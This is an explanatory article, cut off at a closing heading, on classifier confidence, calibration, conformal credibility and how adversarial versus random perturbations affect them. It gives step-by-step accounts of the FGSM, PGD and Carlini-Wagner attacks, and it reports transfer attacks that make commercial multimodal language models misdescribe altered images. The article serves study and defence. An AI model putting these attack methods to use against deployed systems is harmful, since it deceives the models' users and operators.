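# Classifier Confidence Under Adversarial and Random Perturbation

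## What do confidence, credibility and robustness mean for a classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into cats and trucks, or scanned digits into the numbers 0 to 9. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which output a number between 0 and 1, called the confidence, along with each label. People usually read the confidence as the probability that the label is right. Credibility, a score from a branch of statistics called conformal prediction, measures how well an input fits the labelled examples that came before it. Robustness concerns what happens to the label and the scores when the input changes slightly, whether by attack or by chance. A prediction can do well on one of these three properties and badly on another, so each needs its own definition.

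### Logits, softmax and the margin

The last layer of a network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. If z_k is the logit of class k, its softmax probability is

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all classes. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit, and the confidence is that class's softmax probability. Take three classes with logits 5, 3 and 1. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, so the network predicts the first class with confidence 0.87.

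Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all three doesn't change it. The margin is the gap between the top logit and the next one, here 2. With K classes and a margin of m, the confidence lies between 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)) and 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so with ten classes and a margin of 2, it can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.88. A perturbation has to close the margin completely to change the label, but it can change the confidence a lot without doing so. When the confidence is already close to 1, even a large change in the margin may barely affect it. With two classes, a margin of 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995, and doubling the margin adds less than 0.00005, so two predictions that both print as 1.00 may have very different margins.

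The formula doesn't guarantee that the result is the probability of being right. The outputs sum to 1 for any input, even a picture of static. We have to test the classifier to find out whether predictions with a score of 0.87 are right 87% of the time.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct predictions. Of every 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, popularised the usual way of checking this. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, say fifteen bins of equal width, and compares the accuracy in each bin with the mean confidence there. A plot of accuracy against confidence is a reliability diagram, and for a perfectly calibrated classifier it follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error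 (ECE) condenses the plot into one number:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, acc and conf are their accuracy and mean confidence, and n is the number of predictions in all. Suppose 200 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and another 100 have 0.60 for both. The ECE is two thirds of 0.10, or about 6.7%.

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were more accurate than older ones but much worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, the early five-layer network LeNet had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%, with confidence well above accuracy. The training loss seems to be part of the reason, because it falls as the probability of the correct class rises. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly,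 training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single number T, fitted on held-out labelled data, before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 5, 3 and 1 become 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the confidence drops from 0.87 to 0.67. The order of the logits stays the same, so the label does too. For the 110-layer ResNet, temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.26%. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls it arguably the most common calibration method, and notes that the fitted T usually exceeds 1 because networks tend to be overconfident. The 2017 error figures are now out of date. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a comparison in which newer image architectures, including vision transformers,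 combined high accuracy with good calibration.

A low ECE does not guarantee that a classifier's confidence is informative about individual predictions, because ECE is an average over a population of inputs. For example, a classifier that is right 70% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.70 to every prediction has an ECE of zero, but its scores can't be used to tell which predictions are more likely to be wrong. Temperature scaling also assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out data, which is not true of an attacker's inputs.

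### Selective prediction and AUROC

In selective prediction, a system acts on the predictions whose score passes a threshold and defers the rest to a person or a slower model. The results are described by the share of predictions the system accepts and the error rate among them, called the selective risk. Papers on the subject call the accepted share "coverage", but that word means something else in conformal prediction, so "acceptance rate" is safer. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) explains that performance depends on how well the score ranks inputs by likely correctness. The absolute size of the score doesn't matter, since the threshold can be moved.

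AUROC measures that ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. On clean inputs, plain softmax confidence ranks predictions well. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, and it misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images (7.08%). Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.923, so about one pair in thirteen was in the wrong order. A score based on the distance between an image's internal features and the average for its predicted class had an AUROC of only 0.822. With a threshold on entropy (a measure of how spread out the softmax probabilities are), the system accepted 84.8% of the images and misclassified 2.05% of those. These results come from one training run of one network, and Gogulapati tested no corrupted or attacked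 images.

Improving a classifier's calibration does little for the ranking of its confidence scores. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far real systems fall short of an ideal one that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. Calibration methods that only stretch or compress the scale rarely change the order of the scores, so they close little of that gap. Temperature scaling can change the order of two inputs when there are more than two classes, but in the paper's experiments it improved calibration and not ranking. Rabanser and Papernot also note that a method can raise its AUROC and still do worse on accuracy averaged over all acceptance rates.

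Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) showed that the largest softmax probability separated right from wrong predictions well enough to serve as a baseline for later methods. But its average on wrong predictions was high enough to make it misleading on its own.

### Conformal p-values, credibility and conformal confidence

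Softmax compares the classes with one another, so some class gets the highest probability even when the input resembles none of them. Conformal prediction instead compares the input with known examples. It starts from a nonconformity score, which is large when an input looks unusual for a given label. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) uses one minus the softmax probability of that label as the score.

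1. Keep some labelled examples out of training and compute the nonconformity score of each with its true label. These examples form the calibration set. (The name is a coincidence of vocabulary and has no connection with ECE.)
2. For a new input, compute a nonconformity score for every candidate label.
3. The p-value of a label is the share of calibration scores that are at least as large as the score of the new input with that label.

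The predicted label is the one with the largest p-value. Credibility is that largest p-value. Conformal confidence is one minus the second-largest.

Textbook versions count the new input among the examples, which makes the p-value (count + 1)/(n + 1) for a calibration set of size n. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) explains why this is a valid p-value. If the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order, then the true label's score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. For any network, the true label's p-value is therefore 5% or lower in at most 5% of cases.

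Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders (1999), at Royal Holloway, University of London, introduced the pair of measures in *Machine-Learning Applications of Algorithmic Randomness*, deriving it from Kolmogorov's theory of random sequences. They attached each possible label to the new input in turn and measured how plausible the completed data set was as a random draw. The ideal measure of plausibility is not computable, so they approximated it with support vector machines, an older type of classifier. Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1999), in *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility*, tested the two numbers on telling handwritten eights from other digits. The method misread three of 100 test digits. Conformal confidence in those three was 95%, 96% and 99%, and credibility was 4.6%, 4.5% and 0.8%. The early method had to retrain the classifier for every candidate label, but the held-out calibration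 set makes this unnecessary.

To illustrate how a perturbation can affect confidence and credibility, suppose the calibration set holds 750 scores, as Papernot and McDaniel (2018) used for two digit-recognition tasks in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*. They take the plain share of scores, without adding one to the numerator and denominator.

| Input | Calibration scores at least as large: predicted label | Credibility | Calibration scores at least as large: runner-up | Conformal confidence |
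|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 500 of 750 | 0.67 | 6 of 750 | 0.99 |
| Perturbed | 30 of 750 | 0.04 | 6 of 750 | 0.99 |

Adding the ones gives 501/751 and 7/751 for the clean input, which round to the same results.

A conformal confidence of 0.99 means that every alternative to the predicted label fits the known examples badly, not that this prediction has a 99% chance of being right. Shafer and Vovk (2007) stress in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* that such a level describes the procedure before the data arrive, and may no longer give fair betting odds once a particular input has been seen. Credibility measures how well the predicted label itself fits. A credibility of 0.67 means that the label fits about as well as ordinary examples do. It doesn't mean a 67% chance of being right, because the p-values of true labels spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 even when nothing is wrong.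 A credibility of 0.04 means that even the predicted label fits badly, and the input is the likely problem.

The definitions also explain why conformal confidence gave no warning. The runner-up's p-value can never exceed the credibility, so conformal confidence is at least one minus the credibility. When credibility falls to 0.04, conformal confidence must be at least 0.96, even if the input barely resembles anything in the data. The three misread digits show the same pattern.

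*Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) therefore advises trusting a prediction only when conformal confidence is close to 100% and credibility is not low, say at least 5%. In one of its examples, the method read a handwritten 6 as a 4, with a conformal confidence of 98.93% and a credibility of 1.43%. On exchangeable data, a 5% credibility threshold flags at most about one ordinary input in twenty. A flag does not prove an attack, since a letter among digits or a digit in odd handwriting would also trigger one.

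Credibility is only as informative as the nonconformity score used to compute it. Shafer and Vovk classify one iris flower by its sepal length, using three different nonconformity scores. All three favour the correct species, but they give credibilities of 0.32, 0.08 and 1. A nonconformity score based on softmax is vulnerable because an attack that pushes the probability of a wrong class towards 1 also makes the input look typical of that class, which raises credibility. Papernot and McDaniel avoid the softmax by counting the labels of similar training examples. Attacks also undermine the guarantee itself, since a deliberately altered input is no longer exchangeable with the calibration set.

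### Norms and threat models

A perturbation δ changes an input x to x + δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size of δ allowed, so it is meaningful only with a stated measure of size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If these range from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.03 lets an attacker change every value by 0.03, which gives an L2 norm of about 1.66. An L2 budget of 1.66 allows the same faint change everywhere, but it also allows an attacker to change one or two values from 0 to 1.

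A classifier is robust at x in the usual sense if its label stays the same for every perturbation within the budget. This definition doesn't cover confidence, which can vary widely even when the label doesn't change. The budget can be measured in the L2 or L-infinity norm, and results in one may not hold in the other. Qian and Xing used L-infinity attacks in their experiments because ordinary models stayed accurate under L2 attacks with comparable budgets.

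A random perturbation δ, such as sensor noise, does not depend on the model, and researchers usually report its average effect. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model err. To find one, the attacker searches within the budget for the δ that raises the model's loss the most. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model and can compute how each input value affects the loss. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, but this is often enough. Papernot and McDaniel point to earlier work in which attackers controlled a network's predictions without seeing its parameters or training data.

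An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. If a system rejects every input with credibility below 0.05, an attacker who only looks for a wrong label may find inputs that the rule rejects, which makes the defence seem strong. An adaptive attacker looks for a wrong label with credibility of at least 0.05. A white-box attacker, who has full access to the system, is not adaptive if they ignore the rejection rule, because they are then testing the classifier without its defence.

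### Three ways a perturbation can spoil a score

The most familiar failure is a wrong label with high confidence. Suppose the first class is correct in the earlier example, where the logits are 5, 3 and 1. A perturbation that changes them to 3, 9 and 1 makes the network predict the second class with confidence 0.997. A system with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would defer the clean image, which has confidence 0.87, and accept the attacked one.

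A perturbation can also make the confidence misleading while leaving the label correct. Logits of 3.2, 3 and 1 still give the first class, but with a confidence of 0.52, so a system that accepts predictions at 0.8 would send this correct one to a human reviewer. Logits of 9, 3 and 1 raise the confidence to 0.997, although the image contains no better evidence for the class. A perturbation designed to cause either change is a confidence attack. It does not affect accuracy, but it may affect ECE if the shifts do not cancel within a bin.

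The remaining failure, the loss of ranking, can only be seen across a set of predictions. Suppose a classifier makes two correct predictions with confidence 0.9 and 0.8 and two wrong ones with confidence 0.6 and 0.5. Every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. A perturbation then leaves all four predicted labels unchanged but moves the correct pair to 0.7 and 0.55 and the wrong pair to 0.9 and 0.65. Accuracy is still one half and mean confidence is still 0.70, but the correct prediction ranks higher in only one of the four correct–wrong pairs, so the AUROC falls to 0.25. Using a confidence threshold to accept predictions is now harmful, because the first prediction accepted is wrong.

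## How can a tiny deliberate change produce a confident mistake?

An image has thousands of pixel values, and each has some effect on a classifier's logits. An attacker can change every value by an amount too small to notice, choosing the direction of each change to favour the same wrong class. The combined effect can be large enough to change the label and leave the wrong class's logit far above the others, which gives high confidence. A linear model is the simplest model that behaves this way.

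### A linear model with 3,072 inputs

A linear two-class model multiplies each input value x_i by a weight w_i, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

z = Σ_i w_i x_i + b.

With two classes, only the gap between the logits matters, so we can fix the second class's logit at 0 and let z be the first's. The model predicts the first class when z is positive and the second when z is negative. Its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|z|)).

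Suppose the first class is correct and the attacker may change each value by at most ε. Changing x_i by δ_i changes z by w_i δ_i. To lower z as far as possible, the attacker subtracts ε wherever the weight is positive and adds ε wherever it is negative. Each value then lowers z by ε|w_i|, so the total change is

Δz = −ε Σ_i |w_i|.

No other perturbation within the same L-infinity budget lowers z further, because no single term can exceed ε|w_i|.

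Now take an image the size of a CIFAR photograph, with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and let every weight be 0.05 in size, some positive and some negative. The absolute weights sum to 153.6. A budget of 8/255 is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, or about 3% of the range. If the clean image has z = +2.0, the model is 88% confident in the correct class. The attack lowers z by 4.8, to about −2.8, and the model is then 94% confident in the wrong class. (This assumes that no value is so close to 0 or 1 that it can't move by the full amount.)

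| Change to each value | z | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.0 | correct | 0.88 |
| about 3.3/255 | 0.0 | tie | 0.50 |
| 4/255 | −0.4 | wrong | 0.60 |
| 8/255 | −2.8 | wrong | 0.94 |
| 16/255 | −7.6 | wrong | 0.9995 |

At a budget of 8/255, each value contributes less than 0.002 to the shift, but there are 3,072 of them. If the signs of the changes were random, these contributions would mostly cancel. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form of the shift as εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average weight size. The shift grows with n, even though no single input changes by more than ε. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image, so even if its weights were seven times smaller, the same budget would move z by about 34.

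### From weights to gradients

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but we can compute something that plays the same part. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input holds one number g_i per input value, which gives the rate at which the loss J rises as that value increases. For a small perturbation,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + Σ_i g_i δ_i.

This has the same form as the linear model, with g_i in place of w_i. The best choice within the budget is therefore δ_i = ε × sign(g_i). Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

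1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the true label.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every input value, using backpropagation, the procedure that also computes gradients for training.
3. Add ε to each value with a positive gradient and subtract ε from each value with a negative one, keeping the results within the valid range.

The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. On a linear two-class model, it finds the exact worst-case perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

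Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had found the effect a year earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), with a slower search for the smallest perturbation r to the image x that gives a chosen wrong label l. They minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l), a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for label l, and adjusted the constant c until the label changed. On MNIST, a standard set of scanned handwritten digits, the resulting perturbations reduced the accuracy of two small networks to 0% with an average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. On AlexNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, the average distortion was only 0.0065, and the network labelled a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich".

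Some of the altered digits also fooled networks that were not used in the search. Error rates on these networks ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks. This property, called transfer, allows an attacker to work on one model and use the result against another. Szegedy and colleagues reported error rates but not confidence.

Goodfellow and colleagues reported that FGSM, at ε = 0.25, made a simple softmax classifier misread 99.9% of the MNIST test digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper maxout network misread 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. These values of ε are large by later standards, but people can still read the digits easily after a change of 0.25 because the images are nearly pure black and white.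 The CIFAR-10 value applies to rescaled pixel values, so it isn't comparable with 0.1 on the usual scale.

The success of Goodfellow and colleagues' attack is more certain than their explanation that deep networks are "too linear". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly. A network built from common components is made of many linear pieces, and the paper found that the straight path from a clean image to its FGSM version crosses many of them, more than a path in a random direction does. The network is therefore not strictly linear around the image, but many short linear pieces can still form a roughly straight line. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the logit of the wrong class rose almost in proportion to the distance along the path from a clean image to an adversarial one, with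 a correlation above 0.9. The linear approximation seems accurate enough for an attacker to use, even though it is wrong in detail.

### Projected gradient descent

FGSM relies on the gradient at the clean image, which may point the wrong way further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it in this form:

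1. Start at a random point within the budget around the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there, and move every value a small step in the direction of its sign.
3. If a value is now more than ε from its clean value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times, possibly from several starting points, and keep the result with the highest loss.

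For CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8/255 with steps of 2/255. On a network they had trained to resist attacks, FGSM reduced accuracy to 56.1%, and twenty steps of PGD reduced it further, to 45.8%. FGSM alone is enough against an undefended network. At a budget of 0.3, it cut one MNIST classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images. The loss climbed quickly and levelled off at similar values across runs. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would rarely do much better, though a perturbation with a higher loss could still exist.

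### Why some attacks give high confidence and others do not

PGD continues after the label changes. In the two-class model, the loss for the correct first class is log(1 + e^(−z)), and its slope with respect to z is −(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. The size of the slope is 0.12 at the clean image, 0.5 at the boundary between the classes (z = 0), and 0.94 at z = −2.8. Reducing z by a given amount therefore raises the loss more after the label has changed than before. An attacker who maximises the loss will use any budget left at the boundary to increase the model's confidence in the wrong class.

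An attack can make a network more confident than it is on clean images. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 80 steps of PGD and a budget of 0.1, about three times 8/255. Mean confidence was 0.949 on clean test images and 1.000, to three decimals, on attacked ones. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 0.751 to 0.999. The AUROC for telling clean images from attacked ones by confidence was 0.034 on CIFAR-10, which means the attacked image had the higher confidence in about 97% of pairs. A system that accepted only its most confident predictions would therefore have accepted attacked images more readily than clean ones.

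Carlini and Wagner's attack has a different aim. It looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t, by minimising

‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ), where f(x') = max(max_{i≠t} Z_i(x') − Z_t(x'), −κ).

Here Z_i is the logit of class i, and the size of δ is its L2 norm. The difference inside f is the amount by which the strongest other class leads the target. It is positive while the attack is failing and negative once the target leads. The procedure runs as follows:

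1. Choose the target class t and the margin κ by which it should lead.
2. Write each pixel value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, so that the search over w can't produce an invalid image.
3. Minimise the sum by gradient descent.
4. Repeat with other values of c and keep the smallest change that works. If c is too small the label doesn't change, and if it is too large the search neglects the size of the perturbation.

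The parameter κ controls the confidence. With κ = 0, f stops falling as soon as the target class ties for the highest score. The search then only reduces the size of the change, so it ends at the decision boundary, where a ten-class network has a confidence of at most 0.50. With κ = 5, the search continues until the target leads by 5, which gives a confidence of at least 0.94. With κ = 10, the confidence is at least 0.9996. In the linear model above, the smallest successful change is about 3.3/255 per value and gives a confidence of 50%. Increasing the change to the full 8/255 raises the confidence to 94%.

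*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) confirms on CIFAR-10 that raising the confidence parameter, κ, raises the network's confidence in the wrong class, though not steadily. That confidence reached almost 100% in some settings. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that when an example is found with κ = 0, a slight further change may undo the error. Carlini and Wagner also trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and found that the share of adversarial examples that transferred from one to the other rose with κ, reaching nearly 100% at κ = 20.

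With κ = 0, the attack succeeded on every image tested from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity version needed an average change of 0.013 per value, again about 3.3/255, to reach a randomly chosen class. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the attack could produce any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

The names for these two families of attack are confusing. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls FGSM and PGD "minimum-confidence" attacks, referring to confidence in the true class. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) calls attacks with a fixed budget "maximum-confidence", referring to confidence in the wrong class. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019) calls attacks that minimise the change "zero-confidence"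 because they end on the boundary, where the margin is zero but the softmax probability is not. A rule that defers every prediction with confidence below 0.9 would catch most examples that stop at the boundary, but almost none of those that PGD produced in Hein and colleagues' experiment.

### High confidence far from the training data

Networks can also be confidently wrong without any small change to a real image. Most image classifiers have used ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

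Hein and colleagues used this to prove that confidence approaches 1 far from the data. If we multiply an input x by a growing number α, the point αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are finite in number and convex. In that region the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, with fixed weights v_k and constant a_k. The gap between the leading class and each of the others grows in proportion to α, so the softmax probability of the leading class tends to 1. The theorem holds for almost every x, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the same region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

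Pixel values can't grow without limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested it on random noise. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, multiplying the noise by about 8 was typically enough for 99.9% confidence, and for an MNIST network, a factor of 1.5 was enough. These inputs are no longer valid images, but when Hein and colleagues clipped them back to the valid range, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them.

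A partial remedy is to train networks to give every class equal probability on noise images and on the worst nearby perturbations of those images. This reduced a CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on attacked noise from 1.000 to 0.112 without raising its test error, but multiplying noise by about 45 still gave 99.9% confidence.

### Why temperature scaling does not repair this

Guo and colleagues' temperature scaling, fitted on clean data, never changes the predicted label. It therefore preserves accuracy on clean images but cannot correct a wrong label caused by an attack.

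The fitted adjustment is often small. In *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019), the best temperature for one image classifier was 1.124. In the linear example, that temperature would reduce confidence from 94% to 92% for the attacked prediction and from 88% to 86% for the clean one. A temperature of 2 would reduce them to 80% and 73%. The wrong prediction still has the higher confidence, and with two classes no choice of T can reverse that, because dividing both values of z by the same number leaves the larger one larger.

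A single temperature also can't calibrate the scores on both clean and attacked images, since a successful attack can make nearly all predictions with 0.99 confidence wrong. Even an infinite temperature only lowers a ten-class network's confidence to 0.10, which is still too high if every label is wrong. An attacker who knows the temperature T can also aim for a wider margin. With T = 2, restoring 94% confidence in the linear example takes a perturbation of about 12.7/255, while changing the label still takes only 3.3/255. As inputs move far from the data, temperature scaling makes the gap between a ReLU network's logits grow more slowly, but confidence still approaches 1.

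*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that extreme temperatures can hide the weakness by disrupting an attacker's search without making the model more robust. An earlier defence, defensive distillation, had the same flaw. It trained a network at a high temperature and ran it at a temperature of 1, which made the logits very large. Carlini and Wagner found that at a training temperature of 100, the softmax output was often so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounded its gradient to zero. Attacks that relied on this gradient failed, and one attack's reported success rate on MNIST fell from 91% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's own attack, which works on the logits, still succeeded every time. The average change it needed had almost no correlation with the temperature (−0.05).

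### How vulnerable are current models?

Undefended image classifiers remain easy to attack when the attacker has full access to the model. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) tested ImageNet models whose features were learned without labels, including vision transformers and older convolutional networks. Their accuracy on clean images was between 73% and 78%. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced it to about zero. The PGD attack reduced it to between 0% and 9% at one setting, and to between 26% and 58% at a milder one.

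Results like these depend heavily on the perturbation budget, ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend reporting a curve that gives, for each ε, the share of images that no perturbation within that budget can make the model misclassify. Attacks that search for the smallest successful change supply the data for the whole curve. The curves of two models can cross, so a ranking at one budget may not hold at another. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. The curve can also make a model look more robust than it is, because a weak attack may miss a perturbation that exists.

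Multimodal language models, which take images and text and answer in words, usually encode the image with a neural network, which can also be attacked. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used PGD to alter the images given to two open models, which made the models' answers to questions about those images less accurate. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA-1.5 on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack, so higher accuracy on clean images did not mean greater robustness.

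Companies keep the parameters of their commercial models secret, so attackers design the altered image on open models and rely on its effect transferring to the commercial ones. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that starts with a source image and an unrelated target image. The researchers changed each pixel value in the source by up to 16/255 of its range until five open models represented the image much like the target, both as a whole and patch by patch. They then asked a commercial model to describe the altered image. The attack counted as successful if a separate language model gave the descriptions of the altered image and the target a similarity score of at least 0.5. On six commercial models, each tested with 1,000 image pairs, the attack succeeded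 75.0% of the time on average. The researchers repeated the test on five newer commercial models in August 2026.

| Model | Better of two earlier attacks | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The GPT models looked much safer under the earlier attacks than under the new one. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models more robust than their GPT-4.1 counterparts to transferred attacks on images and text, but they too might look less safe under another attack. The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also worked against commercial models, succeeding 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. In *Where Can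 We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog when used through their ordinary browser interfaces.

These success rates depend on a loose definition of success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) required a similarity of 0.9, and its attack succeeded in only about 3% to 15% of cases on models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Versions that reason before answering resisted the attack no better overall. An attacker can often make a current model describe something close to the target, but can much less often get a nearly identical description. The tests measured descriptions, not probabilities, so the direct evidence for high confidence in the wrong answer still comes from classifiers.

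Simple image processing offers only partial protection. On a smaller set of 100 pairs per model, Jia and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 85.5% without a defence. JPEG compression reduced it to 80.3%. DISCO, a learned method for cleaning images, was the most effective of the six defences they tried and reduced it to 58.7%.

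## Why does random noise do less harm, and what does it do to confidence?

An attack works because all its small changes push the logit the same way. Random changes push it both ways and mostly cancel. Take the linear model with 3,072 inputs again, with weights of size 0.05 and z = +2.0 on the clean image, and toss a coin for each value to decide whether it goes up or down by 8/255. Each change moves z by about 0.0016. A sum of n independent steps of equal size typically reaches √n times one step, not n times, so z moves by about

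0.05 × 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 0.09,

which is one standard deviation. The attack moved z by 4.8 with changes of the same size. That is 55 times as far, and 55 is the square root of 3,072. In about two cases out of three, the random changes leave the confidence between 0.87 and 0.89. To change the label, they would have to move z by 23 standard deviations, which in practice never happens. Only if each value moved by about 184/255, most of the brightness range, would one sample in six cross the boundary.

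The cancellation depends on the weight being spread across many inputs. For changes of equal size, the attack's shift is Σ|w_i| / √(Σw_i²) times the typical random shift. This ratio is √n when all n weights are equal in size, but only 1 when a single input has a nonzero weight, because there are no other shifts to cancel its own.

### The square-root-of-dimension result

The comparison is simpler in the L2 norm. Let r be the distance from an image to the nearest point of a flat decision boundary. An attacker can reach the boundary with a perturbation of length r by moving straight towards it. A random direction in d dimensions has a component of only about 1/√d towards the boundary, so a random perturbation must be about √d times as long to reach it. √d is 55 for a CIFAR image and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels.

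*Analysis of Classifiers' Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2018) proves this factor for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) obtains the same scaling for several kinds of noise if the classifier's weights are random, so a single input is unlikely to dominate.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, covered the cases between pure noise and a full attack. They let the attacker search freely, but only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The shortest successful perturbation then has a length of about

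√(d/m) × r.

With m = d this is an ordinary attack, and with m = 1 it is noise in one random direction. For linear classifiers, the theorem shows that the length is within about 15% of this value with high probability when m is at least 250. The range is much wider for m = 1, because a random direction may run almost parallel to the boundary. An attacker who controls only 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation ten times the minimum length, which may still be hard to see. Noise is therefore much less harmful than an attack only if it is almost entirely random.

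For nonlinear classifiers, the result requires smooth and nearly flat boundaries between pairs of classes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard measured flatness by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary, on either side, at its most sharply curved point. This radius must be at least 5d/m times the distance r, which is 500 times r for an attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions and more than 15,000 times r for a single random direction around a CIFAR image. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

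Curvature is hard to measure in thousands of dimensions, so they tested the prediction directly on four networks, with 1,000 images each. For subspaces with as little as 1% of the dimensions, the shortest perturbations they found were on average 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length. Two-dimensional slices through the input space also showed nearly straight boundaries, except where the boundaries of two classes met.

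### Accurate, stable under noise and easy to attack

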